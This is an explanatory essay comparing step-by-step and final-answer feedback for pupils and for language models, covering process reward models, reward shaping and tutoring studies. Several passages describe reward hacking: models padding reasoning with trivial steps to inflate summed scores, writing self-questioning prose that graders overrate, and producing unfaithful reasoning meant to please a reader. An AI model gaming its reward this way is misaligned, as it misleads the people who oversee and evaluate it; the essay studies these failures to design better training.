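# When step-by-step feedback produces understanding and when it produces shallow compliance

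## Feedback on steps, feedback on results, and how to tell understanding from compliance

Feedback on reasoning can address the result or the steps that lead to it. Educational psychologists have long asked what kind of feedback builds a lasting skill. Since 2022, AI researchers have asked a similar question about language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can work through a problem in writing before they answer. Comments on every step may teach the skill or only how to write steps that a grader will accept, and the two can look alike for a while. A fraction problem from primary school illustrates this.

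A pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out both 6s, which leaves 1/4, the right answer. She then simplifies 12/24 by striking out both 2s and gets 1/4 again, but the right answer is 1/2. Her method is unsound because cancelling works only on factors, and the digits of a number stand for parts of a sum (16 means 10 + 6). If the fraction is (10a + b)/(10b + c), striking out b gives the right value only when 9ac + bc = 10ab. Exactly four proper fractions meet that condition: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

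A teacher who marks only answers will tick 16/64, which encourages the pupil to keep striking out digits. On a worksheet of only those four fractions, she would get full marks with an invalid method. From the cross at 12/24 she learns that something went wrong but not what, and she may decide that she struck out the wrong digit. A teacher who marks steps puts a cross beside the striking-out in both sums, including the one with the right answer.

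Marking steps also has a weakness, because a pupil can learn to write the expected sentence without doing what it describes. Suppose the teacher gives marks for "I divide top and bottom by a common factor." At 12/24, the pupil writes that she is dividing by the common factor 2, then strikes out the twos as before and gets 1/4. Two is a common factor, but dividing by it gives 6/12, and a teacher who skims for the phrase will miss the error.

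Language models can show the same gap between stating a concept and using it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven models defined concepts correctly in 94.2 percent of cases but did much worse at using the concepts they had defined. Training can widen such a gap if the grader favors a certain style. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained on scores that another language model gave to its reasoning. The trained model often wrote in an informal, thinking-out-loud manner, and the researchers suspect that the grader treated self-questioning prose as a sign of care, whether or not its claims were true.

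### The terms

Outcome feedback concerns only the final result. Process feedback, or step feedback, concerns the individual steps, and in AI training it is also called process supervision. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured the 16/64 problem with "trace error", the share of correctly answered problems in which the model's working contains at least one wrong step. On grade-school word problems, models that learned from final answers got nearly as many answers right as models that learned to imitate human solutions (16.6 percent wrong against 14.8). The difference in working was larger. With final answers as the direct reward, the best trace error was 12.4 percent, against 3.8 percent for the best process-based method. These figures are rough because the human markers often disagreed. The 12.4 percent would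 be 2.1 if a step counted as wrong only when both markers objected, and 22.8 if one objection were enough.

Specificity is how much detail the feedback gives about what was wrong and what to do instead. A cross at the foot of the page gives little. A cross beside the striking-out is more specific, and "digits are not factors; look for a number that divides both" is more specific still. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment with step feedback for language models. People labelled each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral, and the training used the labels only as far as the first mistake. For a wrong solution, then, step feedback added only the location of the first error to outcome feedback. It gave no reason or correction, so it was much less specific than an ordinary teacher's remark.

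Timing is how soon the feedback comes. A person who gets immediate feedback on a step can change course before taking the next one. In AI work, feedback can show exactly where an error is but still come only after the solution is finished. For example, the scoring model of Lightman and colleagues could grade every step of a finished solution in one pass. Uesato and colleagues also tried scoring steps while the system was still working on the solution. The system wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there.

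Retention is performance after a delay, without the feedback. Transfer is performance on problems that differ from those practised, and it comes in degrees. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a forum review based on about twenty hours of reading, takes its definition of "far transfer" from a book on military and professional training. The book defines it as better performance on problems that resemble the practised ones but differ from them substantially. For example, someone trained to find faults in an industrial process might go on to find them in a telephone network. The book recommends explicitly analysing errors, using both process and outcome feedback, as one aid to transfer.

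### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes before its answer. It can help because the model computes the answer from text that includes this reasoning, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the answer makes use of it.

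Reinforcement learning shifts these probabilities. The model, which researchers call the policy, makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt receives a score. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and the text of low-scoring ones less likely.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the details of one such training run. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A training step covered 32 questions, hence 512 attempts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts. The reward depended on two things only: a correct final answer, and reasoning placed between the required markers. The push on each attempt, its "advantage", was

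A = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. Training with this method raised the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

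The +1.73 applies to the whole attempt. If one of the right attempts had simplified 16/64 by striking out digits, that step would have been reinforced as much as the sound steps around it. Problems like 12/24, where striking out digits gives the wrong answer, would then discourage it. Outcome feedback can weed out a bad method if the practice problems expose it often enough. Process feedback doesn't depend on such problems because it scores each step separately, usually with a second model called a process reward model.

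### Performance and learning

A rising score during practice is weak evidence of a lasting skill. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer, and performance as temporary fluctuations measurable during or just after practice. Either can occur without the other. In one experiment the paper reviews, Air Force trainees practised following a target on a turning wheel until tiredness stopped their performance from improving, but a test after a rest showed that they had kept learning.

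The opposite case matters more for feedback. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, describe an experiment in which people saw invented names once each and then had to recall them three times. When the three recall tests came one after another, people got about 95 percent right during practice but 33 percent half an hour later. When four or five other items came between the tests, they got only about 43 percent right during practice but 41 percent half an hour later. Someone judging by the practice session alone would have chosen the method that led to worse recall. Soderstrom and Bjork report a similar reversal in mathematics. People learning to find the volumes of four kinds of solid solved more practice problems when the problems were grouped by solid, but those who practised in mixed order did better a week later.

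These two experiments varied the schedule of practice, not the feedback. Schmidt and Bjork argued that more frequent feedback about errors can have the same effect, in that it improves performance during practice but may harm later retention or transfer. This is the claim relevant to step-by-step supervision, and the scheduling results alone do not establish it.

To test any such claim, they say, experimenters should wait until temporary effects have passed and then test every group under the same conditions. Suppose one group learning foreign words gets feedback after every word and another after every fifth. If the first group kept its more frequent feedback during the test, nobody could tell what it had learned from what the feedback was still supplying. Asking learners how well a method works can't replace this test. In a study of keyboard training that they cite, the schedules people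 liked best produced the least learning. In *Being Suspicious of the Sense of Ease*, Bjork looks back on the article and names two assumptions that mislead trainers. The first is that whatever improves performance during training is the method to choose, and the second is that training must match in detail the situation it prepares for. A developer who judges a training method by how fast the reward climbs is making the first assumption.

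### Four tests of understanding

A tester can check for understanding in a pupil or a model only indirectly, through four things that should follow from it. A pupil or model that shows only shallow compliance, producing steps that win approval without the skill behind them, should fail at least one of these checks.

**One test is to withdraw the feedback.** The pupil simplifies fractions a week later with nobody marking. For a model, the nearest equivalent is to work without the scoring model, and many published figures were not measured this way. Lightman and colleagues reported that their system solved 78.2 percent of a set of difficult competition-style problems by writing many solutions to each, up to 1,860, and letting the scoring model choose one. The step labels trained only the scoring model, not the model that wrote the solutions. The result is good evidence that step labels produce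 a better scoring model, but the experiment did not test whether a model trained on step feedback keeps a skill once that feedback is gone.

**Changing the problem** can help tell understanding from compliance, but the choice of new problem matters a great deal. Moving from 16/64 to 19/95 would leave the digit-striker undetected, while 12/24 would expose her. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) reports that students carried skills learned from computer tutors into other settings to the degree that they could map the tutor's setting onto the new one. Lightman and colleagues tested their scorers on recent school examinations and competitions in mathematics, physics and chemistry that appeared after the underlying model's training text was collected. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, the scorer trained on steps found a right answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared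 with 63.8 percent for the scorer trained on answers. This again shows transfer by the marker, here to new questions of a familiar kind.

A teacher can test a pupil's understanding by giving her someone else's work, in which 26/65 becomes 2/5 by crossing out the sixes, and asking whether every step is sound. The answer is correct, so checking it will not help her find the error. A public test called ProcessBench similarly asks models to find wrong steps in written mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model for this task without step labels, using about 3,200 solutions marked only right or wrong overall, and had it write out an analysis before each verdict. The model scored 77.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench, far above earlier scorers trained on outcomes. The paper notes that mathematics favours this method because wrong steps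 there usually lead to wrong answers. The pupil's fraction is an exception, since a wrong step leads to the right answer.

**One test is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes.** If the pupil has written that 16/64 equals 2/8 and then 1/4, a teacher can change the 2/8 to 2/7 and ask her to continue. If she works from the written line, she will end with 2/7 or notice the change and object to it. If she writes 1/4 without mentioning the change, she wasn't using the line. A researcher can do the same to a model by editing its chain of thought and letting it continue from the edit. The final answer alone is not enough, because a model that repairs the altered step also returns to 1/4, so the tester has to read the steps in between. Reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer is called faithful reasoning. A model may pass the other three tests without it, solving new problems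 well while its written steps serve mainly to please a reader.

### What may not carry over from people to models

A person who reads feedback can misunderstand, resent or ignore it, but she can also learn from a single remark that digits are not factors and never strike one out again. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training program uses to change the model's weights directly, without the model reading it. The model doesn't get the reason for the reward unless someone also puts it into the text that the model works from.

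The model also makes far more attempts than a pupil does. Skinner (1958), in *Teaching Machines*, worked with a figure of 10,000 to 15,000 responses per pupil per year, already more than a teacher could supervise. The DeepSeek run had about 5.3 million attempts. Even if only one in a thousand contained a move that fooled the marker, the reward would strengthen that move more than 5,000 times. A pupil is unlikely to come across a loophole that often, though she may find one faster by guessing what her teacher likes.

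Tiredness can hide what a person has learned, but a model does not tire. People also have limited working memory. Anderson and colleagues argued that a student who had to work everything out from stated facts would overload it, and that practice turns those facts into ready rules. A model can draw on its whole chain of thought as it writes, and attempts in the DeepSeek run could reach 32,768 tokens and later 65,536. If detailed feedback harms people because it overloads them, there is no strong reason to expect the same harm in a model. A model whose weights stay fixed is also unchanged a month later, so a delay alone does not test whether it forgets. Further training can still damage an old skill, so a test after such training is probably the closer parallel to a retention test.

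### From teaching machines to process supervision

In the 1920s Sidney Pressey built machines that put multiple-choice questions to a student and moved on only after the right choice. Skinner, who credited Pressey with being the first to stress immediate feedback, also wanted students to compose their own answers, advance by steps so small that they could always take them, and see hints gradually "vanish". Six such steps led a child from copying the word "manufacture" to spelling it unaided. From 1983 Anderson and colleagues built computer tutors, one of which checked beginners' programs symbol by symbol and responded to each mistake at once. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on results for language models, and Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed in 2023 with 800,000 human step labels. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning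 with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI presented the result as a gain in safety as well as accuracy, because step rewards train a model directly to reason in ways that people endorse. It added that nobody knew how far the results would hold outside mathematics. In 2025 DeepSeek-AI used no trained scorer for reasoning tasks, because it had found that long training with one leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by means that do not serve the score's purpose. Other researchers kept trying to make step labels cheaper. Some label a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer, and *LeanPRM* (2026) took its labels from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

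## How scores for single steps train a model

A program cuts each solution into steps, usually at line breaks. People or other programs label the steps, and a second model, the process reward model, learns to predict the labels. Developers use its predictions to choose among solutions or to reward the policy (the model that writes the solutions) during training. What the policy learns depends heavily on what the labels measure and on how the training method converts the scores of many steps into credit for each one.

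The scorer is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a score instead of a next word. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) insert a marker after every step, and a small network turns the model's internal state at each marker into a probability that the step is correct. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) takes the score at the last token of the step, for example the line break. In both methods, the score of the third step depends only on the problem and the first three steps, so the scorer can also grade an unfinished solution.

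The labels often record only where the first error is. Suppose a solution has four steps and the first error is in step 3. If the scorer gives the first three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 of being correct, it gives the true label a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.648, and training adjusts the scorer to raise that probability. Its score for step 4 has no effect. Gadetsky and colleagues leave out the steps after the first error because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on an error.

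A trained scorer has three common uses. It can rank complete solutions, as in the experiment of Lightman and colleagues. It can guide a beam search, which resembles the step-by-step selection that Uesato and colleagues tried but keeps several partial solutions instead of one. It can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, where the training program typically assigns each step's score to the last token of that step. Only reinforcement learning can teach the policy anything, because ranking and search don't change its weights.

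### Three sources of labels

**Human judgement** is the most direct source of these scores, and Lightman and colleagues used it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that training their scorer took only about 0.001 percent of the computation that went into the underlying model. The main expense is paying people to follow difficult mathematics line by line.

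**Continuations** replace the person with repeated trials. In Math-Shepherd, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, a program takes a solution up to step t and has a language model finish it N times. The label is then

q(t) = number of continuations that reach the right answer / N.

This method needs only an answer key, but the labels are noisy. If the true chance of success is one half, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of 0.18. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 100 continuations per step, or a thousand for a ten-step solution. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found that it was better to cover more solutions when computation was limited, and to run extra continuations from each point when more was available.

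**Outcome labels alone** are the source for PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses two language models, a reference model and one in training. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, give the formula for this family of methods:

reward of a token = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model),

where β is a constant. A token thus earns a positive reward if the trained model finds it likelier than the reference model does. The program adds up the rewards of all tokens in a solution, converts the total to a probability that the answer is right, and adjusts the trained model until these probabilities fit the known outcomes. Nobody labels a step or runs continuations, which makes it cheap to keep updating the scorer while the policy changes.

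The weakness of this training is that it constrains only the total of the step scores. Four steps scored 0.5 each and four steps scored 5, −3, 0 and 0 both add up to 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the answer is right. Gao and colleagues warn that the scores of single steps may therefore reflect formatting or other accidental signs of success. They trained the score at every point of the text against the final outcome and used the difference between neighbouring points as the step's score. With a small model, this raised the result on ProcessBench, the test of finding wrong steps, from 25.4 to 39.1.

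### A valid step and a promising step

Human labellers usually judge whether a step is valid. Scores based on a model's continuations estimate how likely that model is to succeed from that step on. As Gadetsky and colleagues point out, researchers call both kinds of scorer "process reward models", although the two quantities can differ widely.

When the pupil from the previous section strikes out the sixes in 16/64, her step is invalid, yet every continuation from it reaches 1/4. Its validity is 0 and its chance of success is 1. On hard problems, a valid step can have a low chance of success. If a model solves a competition problem once in twenty attempts, a valid first step may score only 0.05. A stronger model might reach the right answer from the same step nine times in ten, which would raise the score to 0.9 without making the step more valid.

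A solution's four steps might score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. If the scores measure validity, step 3 is probably wrong and step 4 follows correctly from it, so the solution is unsound. If they measure the chance of success, that chance fell sharply after step 3 and recovered after step 4, perhaps because step 4 corrected the mistake. A developer who confuses the two readings could discard a good solution or reward a bad one.

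Some methods try to infer whether a step is correct from the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a scorer on outcomes and shows that, with ideal training, its score partway through a solution estimates that chance. The method then looks for sudden drops in the score. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2, for example, is a relative loss of 78 percent, and if that exceeds a set threshold, the method labels the step as the first error. This can catch mistakes that make a right answer less likely, but not the struck-out sixes, which never lower the chance of success.

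Gadetsky and colleagues tried to estimate validity without human labels or an answer key. They inserted "correct" and "incorrect" marks between the steps of several solutions and used a language model to measure how plausible each arrangement of marks was. They then trained a scorer to predict the plausible arrangements. The scorer located the first error in a solution up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when judging each solution separately. The method depends on the language model's ability to recognize sound reasoning, so an error that the model rates as plausible can remain in the labels.

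When a policy is supposed to learn sound methods, this difference matters more than the number of labels. Scores based on the chance of success are outcome feedback spread over the steps. They can locate an error in a solution more precisely than an answer key can, but like an answer key, they don't detect bad methods that happen to work.

### How the scores combine

With n steps, three simple ways to combine scores are

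sum: r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

minimum: min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

total change: (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀.

Here, r is the score of a step, V is the score of the solution so far, and V₀ is the score before the first step. Suppose V₀ is 0.5 and a model adds three trivial steps, such as restatements of the question, before the four-step solution above. The scorer gives each trivial step 0.95.

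| | Original four steps | With three trivial opening steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 |
| Sum | 2.9 | 5.75 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total change | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The padding nearly doubles the sum of the scores without improving the solution. Averaging the scores makes the gain smaller but doesn't remove it. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. In this example, the padding lowers that product slightly, from 0.146 to 0.125.

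By default, reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones, often with later rewards counting for less. Even a trivial opening step therefore gets credit for everything after it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses for single steps can favour longer attempts or delay the end of a task. A one-time bonus doesn't accumulate this way, but it can still change which attempt scores best.

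### Credit from the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that researchers usually ranked solutions by their lowest step score but trained policies on the sum. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum for training too. If step w has the lowest score, the credit for step t is

G(t) = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

In the four-step example, the first three steps each get 0.2 and the fourth gets 0. Steps before the worst one get the same credit as it does because they led the model to it. Later steps get 0 because they can no longer change the minimum.

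In practice PURE approximates this rule by multiplying every score by a weight and leaving the rest of the training program as it was:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

Low scores get high weights, and a smaller T makes the contrast stronger. With T = 0.1, the weighted scores of the four steps add up to 0.202, and the padding raises that total only to 0.203. With T = 1, the padding raises the total from 0.62 to 0.74. The protection against padding depends on the value of T the developer chooses.

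Cheng and colleagues compare the two rules on a real attempt with nine steps. The first three steps described a plan and the other six carried it out, with several mistakes. The scorer gave the incorrect steps negative scores. Under the sum, the planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps received negative credit, including a correct one that had scored 0.90. Updating the model on these credits makes it more likely to plan and less likely to carry out the solution. Under the minimum, all nine credits were negative, and the most negative, −0.32, went to the first incorrect step.

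The difference was large in training as well. Runs that summed the step scores collapsed early, while runs that used the minimum score matched the performance of runs trained on answers, with about 30 percent as many updates. The scorer in these runs had learned from the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues. The minimum suits such labels well because one invalid step makes an argument unsound. It suits estimates of success less well, because a model that makes an error and then repairs it still gets the low score. It also favours short answers, since another step can lower the minimum but never raise it, and some policies drifted towards single-step answers.

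### Rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Padding is a new form of an old problem, which Klassen (2016) explains with a bicycle example in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each trip forward and back gains 1 point. A rider who may continue forever therefore scores more by never arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a learning program for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The program rode in circles around the starting point.

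Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Every state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a language model, the state is the problem together with the text so far. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The theorem states that any behaviour that is best with these extra rewards is also best without them, and vice versa. On the bicycle's route, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 give 3 points for each move forward and take away 3 for each move back, so going round in circles gains nothing.

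The proof rests on cancellation. When the extra rewards along a path are added up, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For a path of N moves, what remains is

total with extra rewards = original total + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

The starting potential is the same whatever the learner does, so it can't affect the choice between behaviours, but the final potential can, which is why the theorem needs a condition on final states. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the extra rewards, the first ending is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends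 fixes this. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves the same result for potentials that depend on the whole history of an interaction, again with the potential set to zero at the end.

Ng and colleagues also showed that any other form of extra reward, apart from rescaling the original rewards, can make a worse behaviour earn the most reward unless the designer knows more about the task.

The total change in the table above almost has the required form, with γ = 1 and the scores as potentials. Its step rewards are +0.4, 0, −0.7 and +0.7. But the final score is 0.9, and the theorem requires it to be 0, so a policy could gain reward by producing finished solutions that the scorer overrates. Setting the final potential to 0 changes the last reward to −0.2 and the total to −0.5. Every solution to this problem then has the same total, regardless of its length or whether it is sound, so only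 the reward for the answer can distinguish them.

Such rewards can still speed up learning, because they arrive earlier. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is a state's value under the best possible play. With this potential, the learner would see after each move whether it had made a mistake. An estimate of the chance of success is a natural approximation to it, which is a good argument for labels from continuations.

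The same guarantee limits what step rewards can teach. If a pupil gets full marks for 16/64 = 1/4 by any method, then under rewards of this form, striking out the 6s remains exactly as good as dividing by 16. A developer who wants the policy to prefer the sound method has to use step rewards that change which behaviour is best. The theorem doesn't cover those rewards, and their safety depends on how accurate the scorer is.

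Language model training also departs from the theorem in several ways. The classical theorem assumes a fixed potential, but many systems update the scorer during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed scorer for that reason. Grześ, however, cites earlier work that extends the theorem to changing potentials under mild conditions. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods and finds that nobody has settled how fast rewards can change before learning becomes unstable. *TACO* (2026), which rewards a language model for the change in correctness after it uses a tool, uses the theorem only to argue for the form of its reward. Its training rescales rewards within groups of attempts and estimates the potential imperfectly, so the exact guarantee doesn't hold.

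*SHAPE* (2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee. A pure difference of potentials neither rewards nor penalizes padding, and *SHAPE* aims for shorter reasoning. It therefore lowers γ for longer stretches of text, which subtracts roughly (1 − γ)Φ(s) from the reward. With γ = 0.95, the penalty for a long stretch is 0.045 when the chance of success is 0.9, but only 0.01 when it is 0.2. The model can therefore explore at length with little penalty while it is stuck, but loses more reward for continuing once it has nearly finished.

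### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step's reward should measure how much the step changes the chance of success. They call the model whose chance they measure the prover, written μ. If Q is the prover's chance of reaching the right answer after a given step, the progress made by step h is

A(h) = Q(after step h) − Q(after step h − 1).

The policy is then trained on the outcome reward plus this progress multiplied by a weight α. Restating the question doesn't change the prover's chance of success, so it earns about zero. If Q itself were the reward, the restatement would earn the full chance of success, and policies trained on such rewards from a strong prover ended up only rephrasing the question.

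Setlur and colleagues found that a prover should distinguish clearly between the policy's steps without ranking them too differently from how the policy's own results would. Using the policy as its own prover adds nothing, because ordinary reinforcement learning already credits each step for how it changes the policy's chance of success. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds after good and bad steps alike, and a very weak one fails after both.

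One way to build a prover is to let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If the policy's chance of success is p, the prover's is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose the policy succeeds 10 percent of the time from one step and 20 percent from another. With K = 4, the prover succeeds 34 and 59 percent of the time, so the gap grows from 10 points to 25. With K = 32, it succeeds 97 and 99.9 percent of the time, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points. In search experiments with a small model, 4 attempts worked better than 2 or 32. A prover can also be weaker than the policy. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-weight model was the best prover for a 9-billion-weight policy, and training reached the accuracy achieved with outcome rewards about six times faster.

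The prover affects training only because the update credits each step with its own progress and not that of later steps. If the update included later progress, the differences would cancel, as in the shaping theorem, and leave the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success before the step. That chance is the same for every step the policy could choose at that point, so on average the prover would have no effect on the update.

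In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) give two proofs that favour rewarding progress over rewarding the chance of success. The first shows that if each step is rewarded for the progress it makes under any fixed prover, the behaviour with the highest total is also the best by the original reward. The second shows that this can fail when the reward is the chance of success itself. In a task they construct, the behaviour that maximises the summed chances earns less than the best behaviour by at least a third of the full reward.

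Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards should not mainly judge mathematical correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to an answer. This is reasonable if the goal is right answers. But a policy trained this way gets credit for striking out digits whenever that improves the prover's chance of reaching the right answer, so higher accuracy under such rewards is weak evidence that the policy has learned valid methods.

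### What step labels can teach that answers cannot

Labeling every step costs more than labeling only the final answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a legal compliance assistant whose reasoning takes 12 steps. Process supervision needs a label for each step, while outcome supervision needs only one for the final verdict. The extra labels might seem necessary, since a wrong verdict alone doesn't show which of the 12 steps contains the mistake.

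Jia and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the disadvantage of outcome labels is much smaller than this suggests. They assume that every step has a true reward and that outcome supervision provides only the total for each attempt. Their procedure searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. A shopper could work out the price of each item in the same way from many varied receipts that list only the items bought and the total. The procedure then fills in the missing step rewards, and any method designed for process supervision can use the result.

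For attempts with H steps and a collection of n attempts, the error in judging how good a policy is has an upper bound proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

|R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. C measures coverage: how much more often the policy takes some step in some state than the policy that produced the data did. Halving the error takes four times as much data. Ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as much data according to the bound, though the true requirement may be lower. Jia and colleagues call the two kinds of supervision equivalent only up to such polynomial factors, which can matter a great deal to someone with a fixed budget.

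The proof rules out an exponential disadvantage for outcome labels. Suppose an attempt consists of ten yes-or-no choices, the data come from random choices, and the policy always chooses yes. Any sequence of ten choices has a probability of 1/1,024 in the data. If the state records only which choice comes next, the policy takes each step only twice as often as it occurs in the data, so C is 2. Before this proof, a natural analysis of outcome labels would have used the figure for whole sequences, 1,024. The smaller figure suffices because attempts that pass through the same state share information. If the estimated rewards were too high before a shared state and too low after it, the errors could cancel in one attempt, but they would show up in other attempts with different combinations of beginnings and endings.

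This advantage largely disappears when a model writes text. The state then includes everything the model has written, so two solutions never share a state again once they differ. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps essentially becomes coverage of whole sequences when each token counts as a step. In the example, C is then 1,024. Step labels have the same poor coverage, so the comparison between the two kinds of supervision may still hold, but neither has a strong guarantee.

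The proof has three other important assumptions. The set of candidates must contain the true reward function. The data must already exist when learning starts, and the proof leaves open what happens when a policy generates its own data as it learns. The third assumption matters most for understanding. The outcome must be the sum of the same step rewards that process supervision would reveal, and the correctness of a final answer doesn't meet this condition because it isn't a count of valid steps. On the pupil's worksheet of four fractions, no number of labels on the answers could distinguish striking out digits from proper division, but a single label on the striking-out step would.

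A policy that trains on its own attempts may also succeed too rarely to learn from them. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. On average, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, and only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Under DeepSeek-AI's rule, the model learns nothing from a group without a success. An accurate step scorer would find about eight attempts with a good first step and eight without, so the model could start learning immediately.

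Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that some problems a neural network can't feasibly learn from answers alone become learnable when its training text includes the intermediate results. Their main example is parity. The input is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether a hidden selection of them contains an odd number of ones. Someone who knows all but one of the selected bits still has only an even chance of guessing the answer, so gradual training has no partial progress to build on. If the training text gives the running parity after each selected bit, each step depends only on the previous result and the next selected bit, and the network can learn the task. The proof covers any task that breaks down into a manageable number of simple steps, each of which uses only a few earlier results.

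This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, who count examples and assume that the learner can find the best-fitting reward function, however long the search takes. The proof here concerns training time. For strings of n bits, slightly more than n random examples are usually enough to determine the hidden selection, and one can find it by solving a system of equations, but training by small adjustments can't find it in a reasonable time.

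Wies and colleagues also gave the network more than a score, because their training text contained the correct intermediate results for it to imitate. In the parity task, a right-or-wrong verdict on each step would be nearly as informative, since a running parity that isn't 0 must be 1. But most steps in a mathematical argument have several right versions and many wrong ones, so after a low score the policy has to find a better step by trial and error.

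## What is gained by showing where the reasoning went wrong

Feedback on only the final answer leaves learners to guess which step failed if the answer is wrong, and it credits any unsound steps that still led to a right answer. Feedback on each step might fix both problems. Experiments with students mostly concern the first problem, while experiments with language models also measure how often unsound steps earn credit.

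A wrong answer can leave a lot of guessing about where the reasoning went wrong, as a problem from *A Step-Based Tutoring System to Teach Underachieving Students* (VanLehn, Milner and colleagues, 2023) shows. A jet flies at 537 metres per second. Six seconds after it passes overhead, someone fires a missile that flies at 750 metres per second. How long must the missile fly to catch the jet? The solution needs four equations. Two calculate the distances the jet and the missile travel by multiplying speed by time. The third makes the two distances equal, and the fourth makes the jet's time six seconds longer than the missile's. The answer is 3,222/213, or about 15.1 seconds.

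A student who instead adds the six seconds to the missile's time gets −15.1. She can see that something is wrong, and a grader who marks only the answer will confirm it, but the mistake could be in any of the four equations. A tutor who marks each equation shows her that it is in the fourth.

### Tutors that respond to each step

In *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (2011), where ITS stands for intelligent tutoring systems, VanLehn relates the value of feedback to the number of inferences a student makes before getting a response. A student who is told "wrong" after a short chain of inferences can find the mistake easily, because there are fewer places to look than after a long one.

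He published the evidence the same year, in a review of tutoring studies. Computer tutors that responded only to answers raised scores by an average of 0.31 standard deviations compared with no tutoring, based on 165 comparisons. Tutors that responded to each step raised them by 0.76, based on 28 comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.31 would move an average student to the 62nd percentile of the untutored group, and a gain of 0.76 to the 78th.

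The difference between 0.31 and 0.76 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two figures come mostly from different studies, with different students, subjects and tests. The review includes only two direct comparisons of the two kinds of tutor. Their average effect was 0.40 in favour of step feedback, but only one was statistically reliable. Step-based tutors also usually offer hints, so the figures combine the benefit of locating an error with the benefit of advice about it.

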